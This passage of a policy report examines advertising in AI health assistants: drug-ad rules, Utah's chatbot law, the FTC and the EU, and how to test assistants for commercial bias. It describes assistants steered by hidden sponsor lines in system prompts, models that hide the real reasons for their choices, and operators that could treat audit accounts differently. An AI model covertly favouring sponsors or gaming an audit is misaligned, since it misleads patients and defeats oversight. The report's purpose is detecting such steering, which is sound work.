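In 2026 the consumer organisation Public Citizen petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ban advertising of prescription drugs to the public. Before 1997 the FDA required broadcast commercials to include so much information about side effects that few companies bought airtime. From 1997 it let companies give the main risks and refer viewers elsewhere for the rest. Spending on advertising to the public rose from about $1.3 billion in 1998 to $8 billion in 2024.

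The FDA has proposed bringing back fuller risk information in television and radio commercials. Public Citizen considers this inadequate because the agency rarely reviews advertisements before they appear. From 2017 to 2023, the FDA office responsible for drug promotion sent 40 warning letters, only seven of them about sponsored posts on social media. The old rule would also work poorly for assistants, because it discouraged advertising by making commercials long and expensive, and an advertiser in a chatbot could add a page of side effects at almost no cost.

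Some of Public Citizen's evidence is strong. It cites research on the 73 drugs advertised most on television from 2015 to 2021, which found that 71.3 per cent of the advertising spending went on drugs with little added benefit. But its claim that the advertising has "no measurable public health benefit" is too strong. Both Shapiro's research on absence from work and the experiment with actors asking for antidepressants, which Public Citizen cites, found some benefits.

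These benefits are a better argument for television commercials than for advertising in assistants, because an assistant can suggest seeing a doctor without an advertiser paying for it.

### Utah's rule for mental health chatbots

Utah took a narrower approach in a 2025 law, HB 452. The operator of a mental health chatbot may advertise a product during a conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any business relationship behind it. The operator may not use what a person types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. The chatbot can still suggest seeing a licensed therapist. The state can fine operators up to $2,500 per violation.

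This applies the journals' principle to software by separating the choice of advertisement from the subject under discussion. But the law does not require the operator to keep the advertisement out of the model's context. An operator could comply by labelling a randomly chosen advertisement, which could still affect the answer if the model received it.

Utah's law covers chatbots that hold therapy-like conversations if the supplier presents them as able to treat or help manage a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that they can. A general-purpose assistant may fall outside this definition even when someone uses it for that purpose. Gross and van Kolfschooten report in *Advertising to the distressed* that around 10 per cent of ChatGPT's then 800 million weekly users used it for emotional support. A law based on the subject of the conversation instead of the type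 of product would protect more of these users. It could also cover someone asking about blood pressure, whom the Utah law does not protect.

### What bans could cost

A ban on advertising could reduce free access. Deakin University's *Why ads in AI were always likely* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to burn through $115 billion in five years. Free access would fall further for doctors' AI assistants, which depend more on drug makers. In their 2026 review *OpenEvidence*, the librarians Martyniuk and McNeil list a price of $579 a year for UpToDate, a competing reference service that doctors pay for.

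Based on the earlier estimate of OpenEvidence's revenue, a subscription of a little over $200 a year could replace its advertising revenue if every user paid. Many would stop using the product, so the price would have to be higher, and doctors in small or poor practices would be the most likely to lose access. Hospitals or public health systems could pay for these doctors' subscriptions, but a ban alone would not make that happen.

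Banning prescription drug advertising in public assistants would cost much less. OpenAI does not currently sell such ads, so a ban would mainly prevent a future change of policy. Such changes can come quickly. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026.

In the United States, a ban would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts allow the government to restrict truthful advertising of a legal product only if the restriction directly serves a substantial public interest and is no broader than necessary. Public Citizen argues that drug advertising to the public is inherently misleading and therefore unprotected. It adds that a ban would be justified even if it were not misleading, because weaker rules have failed and people can now find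 reliable information elsewhere. The first argument is hard to apply to an accurate advertisement that gives a drug's risks and benefits clearly. The second is more plausible, but a court might still ask why the FDA could not require better advertisements instead.

Public Citizen's petition has another legal weakness. The statute it relies on lists what a drug advertisement must contain, and a court might doubt that this lets the FDA forbid such advertisements altogether. Congress could give the FDA clearer authority. In 2025, Senators Bernie Sanders and Angus King introduced a bill to ban drug advertising, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Assessing the Case Against Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (2025).

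Rules that only require separation could face similar challenges. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of individual doctors' prescriptions for marketing. An advertiser might argue that Utah's ban on using conversations to choose advertisements is like the Vermont law. Utah could reply that its law protects what patients say in confidence, while Vermont's restricted marketers but let others use the same records. Kickback laws are easier to defend because they restrict payments for recommendations and still let companies advertise openly.

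Bans can also shift promotion to channels that regulators don't control. Canadians see American drug commercials despite Canada's restrictions. Public Citizen cites a 2008 study of three drugs that linked this advertising to greater Canadian use of tegaserod, a bowel drug that later left the market because of heart risks.

Marketing aimed at the web pages that assistants read is another such route. Crossman and colleagues note that UK rules stop healthcare providers from claiming to be better than an identifiable competitor. But a patient can ask an assistant which surgeon is best, and the assistant may make a comparison that the rules bar the surgeon from advertising.

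Companies can already use these routes, though a ban might increase how much they spend on them. The greater danger is a ban that removes labelled advertising but leaves hidden payments alone. An operator that could no longer sell space below its answers would have more reason to accept money for a line in the system prompt, which users cannot see. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by first banning any payment to influence the content of health advice, regardless of who ultimately pays for the product. This would close the gap in the kickback law for supplements and other products that patients buy themselves. Operators could still fund free access with advertisements kept separate from the answers.

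## Testing assistants for commercial bias, and enforcing the result

Rules that keep sponsors out of an assistant's answers protect patients only if someone can detect when an operator breaks them. A counterfactual test can detect violations because a tester can ask an assistant the same question as many times as needed, which is impossible with a doctor. Shryock reports that Omar and colleagues recommend that developers and health systems test their own products this way.

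### How to run the test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an assistant favours its sponsors' drugs. Its staff could proceed as follows:

1. Doctors with no ties to the sponsors write several hundred patient cases. Before anyone sees the assistant's answers, they agree on four acceptable drugs for each case and record the prices.
2. The assistant has to choose from those four drugs, so a changed answer can't result from a different list. A smaller set of open questions shows whether it leaves drugs out when it has no list.
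3. A computer picks which of the four drugs to advertise and shuffles the order of the list. Some questions come with no advertisement, and others come with one of similar length for something irrelevant, such as a car, in case any extra text changes the answers.
4. The staff ask each question several times, in new conversations with the assistant's memory switched off. They run all the versions over the same hours, so that an unannounced update affects them equally.
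5. They compare the answers for choice, wording, omissions and cost.

The same steps work for a line in the system prompt if the hospital can add and remove it.

Software can count how often the assistant chose each drug. Wording and omissions are harder to measure, though testers can count the words about each drug and check whether the answer mentions a cheaper alternative or a common side effect. Maier and colleagues had three AI judges check whether the same 1,000 answers about flights hid a sponsorship. The rate was 5 per cent according to one judge, and 33 and 34 per cent according to the other two. People should therefore also read a good sample of the answers.

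To measure the effect on cost, the staff can compare the average price of the drugs recommended with and without the advertisement. A shift towards an equally suitable drug at no extra cost would be steering but not distortion.

### How many answers the test needs

Suppose the assistant chooses a certain drug in 35 per cent of answers without an advertisement, and the staff want to be able to detect a rise to 38 per cent. The usual formula for the number of answers needed in each arm (with and without the advertisement) is:

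n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.35 and 0.38. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The calculation is:

n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.2356) ÷ 0.0009 = about 4,000

The number of answers needed depends mostly on the size of the rise. About 240 per arm would be enough to detect the 12.6-point shift that Omar and colleagues found, but detecting a one-point rise would take about 36,000.

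The formula assumes that every answer is independent, so 4,000 answers about one patient would not be enough. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) asked seven models each question five times. On average, the models gave their most common choice between 73 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model. More repeats would not show how the advertisement affects the answer for a different patient, such as someone with kidney disease.

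Suppose the advertisement raises the sponsor's share by 3 points on average, but the effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points. The smallest number of cases that could reliably detect the average effect, even with unlimited repeats, is:

(2.8 × 15 ÷ 3)² = 196

On the same assumption, a test with 33 cases, the number Omar and colleagues used, could reliably detect only an average effect of about 7 points or more. The effect they found was well above that. A hospital worried about smaller effects should pay for writing more cases before paying for more repeats.

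An assistant also should not pass just because the test found no significant difference, since a test with too few cases can miss even a large shift. The staff should decide beforehand how large a shift they would tolerate, and pass the assistant only if the results rule out anything larger. Ruling out a 3-point shift in either direction takes about 4,300 independent answers per arm, assuming the advertisement has no effect.

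### Changing many features at once

Gillani and Baig's audit, published in August 2026, shows how one test can measure several influences. They asked the models to choose among five fictional family doctors. A computer independently varied each doctor's patient rating, number of reviews, fee, years in practice and several other features, including a name that suggested a gender and ethnicity. It also shuffled the list. The audit used 3,024 sets of five doctors and produced 40,068 usable answers.

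The computer varied each feature separately, so doctors who charged $90 had about the same mix of ratings, names and list positions as those who charged $190. Any consistent difference in how often the models chose each group must therefore have come from the fee. The same answers also show the effect of every other feature.

| Change to a doctor's profile | Effect on the chance of a recommendation |
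|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 points |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 points |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 points |
| Fifth in the list instead of first | −6.2 points |
| Woman's name instead of a man's | +2.5 points |

Gillani and Baig also expressed these effects in dollars. A doctor lost 20 points when the fee rose by $100, or a fifth of a point per dollar. Being first in the list added about 2.25 points compared with the average of the other positions, the same as charging $11 less. A test of drug advice could use this method to estimate how much more a sponsor could charge before the assistant stopped favouring its product.

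The smaller influences seldom appeared in the models' stated reasons. List position appeared in at most 4 per cent of them, and gender in at most 0.03 per cent. Asking an assistant why it chose a drug therefore cannot replace comparing its answers.

The audit did not include sponsors, though a tester could add sponsorship as another random feature. Names within the same group had different effects, so part of the apparent preference for women may reflect how familiar particular names were to the models. Brand names could cause the same problem in a drug test, which is a good reason to rotate the advertising among all four drugs in a case.

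Six of the seven models were small and can be downloaded by anyone, and the seventh was GPT-4o mini, so the figures may not apply to the assistants most patients use. Gillani and Baig fixed their questions before collecting the data, so anyone can ask a newer model the same questions.

### What outsiders cannot test

Outside testers usually access a model through a service for software developers, which may not include the advertisements, instructions or memories in the public product. They could find that advertising easily sways the model without learning whether the public product exposes the model to any.

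| What outsiders lack | Access that would help |
|---|---|
| The live product with real advertisements and user histories | Test accounts with invented histories, where the tester can turn advertising on and off |
| Knowledge of changes between versions | Dated version numbers, notice of each release and continued access to the old version |
| Instructions and partnership deals | The current system prompt, and a copy of the assistant without the partner's line |
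| The role of revenue in training and product tests | The company's rules for rewarding and releasing models, and its test results, under a confidentiality agreement |

An operator can run a better test than any outsider. It could withhold advertisements from a random 1 per cent of real conversations and report how often each drug was mentioned with and without advertisements. Nobody outside the company would have to read patients' messages. The comparison would also detect advertisements that change what users ask next, as in the case of the underdiagnosed heart condition. An outside auditor would still need to check the counts, and should do some testing through ordinary accounts, because an operator could recognise official test accounts and treat them differently.

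Revenue signals are the hardest to investigate because a counterfactual test cannot detect them, but company records could reveal some. In the invented sleep example, the company released the higher-earning of two versions every month for a year. If it had really chosen by coin toss, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 4,000. Real versions also differ in quality, so an auditor would have to consider whether the more profitable ones were better.

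### Who could play the part of medicine's independent checkers

In most hospitals, a formulary committee of doctors, pharmacists and others decides which drugs the hospital will stock or prefer, so individual doctors don't have to judge drug companies' claims alone. The committee compares a new drug with older ones on benefit, safety and price. Members with ties to a drug's maker may have to declare them or leave the decision to others.

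A hospital could give this committee the same authority over an assistant. It could put the committee's list of drugs and their prices in the model's context and instruct the model to give a reason whenever it recommends a drug that isn't listed. The committee could also write the test cases and decide what counts as a pass. The test would still be needed because a sponsor could influence which of the listed drugs the assistant recommends.

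A patient at home has no such committee. Her insurer has a formulary, but it may reflect the rebates the insurer negotiated, which are also a secondary interest. A public health agency could publish a list for assistants to use, but would have to keep it current.

Academic detailing is meant to counter drug companies' sales visits. Pharmacists or other trained visitors with nothing to sell go to doctors' offices and discuss the evidence on a drug. Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai tested it in a randomised trial of 435 doctors in four US states, published in 1983. The trial covered three groups of drugs they considered overused. Doctors offered visits and printed material reduced their prescribing of these drugs by 14 per cent compared with doctors offered neither. Printed material alone made no significant difference.

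A publicly funded assistant with no sponsors could have similar conversations at a much lower cost per doctor. However, the pharmacists approached doctors who had not asked for help, while an assistant usually responds only when asked, and a doctor who is confident in a heavily promoted drug may never ask. A hospital could test the assistant by offering it to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their prescriptions with those of other doctors.

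### What the FDA can do

The FDA regulates prescription drug advertising under section 502(n) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as Tiber Creek Group's *FDA Regulation of DTC Drug Advertising* (2026) explains. The section applies to a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor, so it doesn't normally cover the company that runs an assistant. If a drug maker paid for a sentence in the assistant's answers, the FDA could probably treat it as the maker's advertisement and object if it left out the drug's risks.

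The closest precedent may be an FDA warning letter from September 2025 about sponsored links for Relexxii, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The links gave no risk information, according to King & Spalding's *Prescription Drugs and Biologics 2025 FDA Advertising & Promotion Enforcement Letters*. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2026) reports that the letter was part of a wider crackdown, in which the FDA issued more than 60 letters at the start, on 9 September 2025, and at least nine more in 2026 by 9 March, compared with five in all of 2024. The FDA also plans to extend its oversight to sponsored content on all platforms, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct to Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising*.

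None of this deals directly with AI assistants. Cober, a former official who spent eight years in the FDA office that oversees drug promotion, said in March 2026 that the agency had no guideline on using AI in promotion (RAPS, 2026). A more basic gap is that the FDA judges whether an advertisement is truthful and balanced, and an advertisement can be both and still change a model's recommendation. An assistant could therefore fail the counterfactual test even if no drug maker had broken the advertising rules.

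The FDA can regulate some medical software as a device, which would let it deal with the operator directly. But in 2016 Congress exempted much of the software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided the clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A sponsored assistant with good citations might qualify for the exemption, even if doctors seldom opened them.

### What the FTC can do

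The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against the operator under the federal law prohibiting deceptive business practices. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* summarises these as material statements, omissions or practices that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect her decision about a product. An FTC notice in the Federal Register (2016) gives paid endorsements presented as experts' independent opinions as one example of disguised advertising. An assistant that recommends a drug because of a hidden payment looks much the same.

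In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers. The announcement (FTC, 2026) concentrates on ideological aims, but the draft says deception is illegal "whether motivated by profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else". *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) quotes this passage and opposes the draft, arguing that the First Amendment bars the FTC from policing the objectivity of AI answers in general. But it accepts that advice about products may be deceptive if it rests on a hidden financial interest. Applying the FTC's powers to sponsored health advice is therefore one of their less disputed uses.

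The draft adds little legal force. A policy statement is the least binding tool the FTC has, according to BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), and the agency appears not to have issued a final version by early December. The FTC can already sue companies or demand their records. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It could use similar demands to obtain the product tests and partner contracts that outside testers can't see.

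The FTC's best case may rest on an operator's own promises. Szóka and colleagues argue that the agency has challenged claims about the content of publications only when the claims were easy to check and concerned health. In 1967, for example, it ruled against a publisher that advertised a health encyclopedia as a way to prevent most diseases. By that standard, a promise to be "useful and reliable" is too vague to enforce. OpenEvidence's promise that advertisers cannot influence its content is much more specific. A counterfactual test could show that it was false, but the test would have to use the live product with OpenEvidence's own advertisements.

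Disclosure could also defeat an enforcement case. Under the draft, companies may reduce their liability by clearly telling users about the steering, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Placing the disclosure only in their terms of service would not be enough. But even with a disclosure that satisfies the FTC, an assistant could still steer its users, as the labelled chatbot did in the book experiment.

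### The states and the European Union

State attorneys general can enforce their own consumer protection laws without waiting for the FTC. In June 2026 a coalition of them was investigating OpenAI, and New York had subpoenaed the company for records on advertising, user data and protections for minors. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). This is the US investigation closest to sponsored advice, though the request for advertising records does not mean the states suspect that advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers.

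States can also pass new rules, as Utah did for mental health chatbots. In its draft, the FTC suggests that federal law overrides state laws that force companies to distort their systems' answers. The digital rights group EFF (2026) replies that the agency has no power to override state AI laws. A state law requiring operators to keep advertising out of health advice should be less likely than most to be overridden, because it would not require them to change a truthful answer.

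The larger gap is that none of these US powers routinely requires an operator to run a counterfactual test or let an outsider run one. Investigations usually start after someone becomes suspicious, and a patient who received a reasonable answer has no reason to suspect anything.

European law comes closer to requiring such tests. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must pay for independent audits every year, keep a public archive of their advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. These duties apply to an assistant only if it counts as one of those services, which is easier to argue if it searches the web than if it only converses. The auditors check whether the company complies with the act, so they might never compare answers with and without a sponsor. The EU's AI Act also bans manipulative techniques that seriously impair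 people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A small shift in recommendations from one suitable blood pressure drug to another would probably not meet that threshold.
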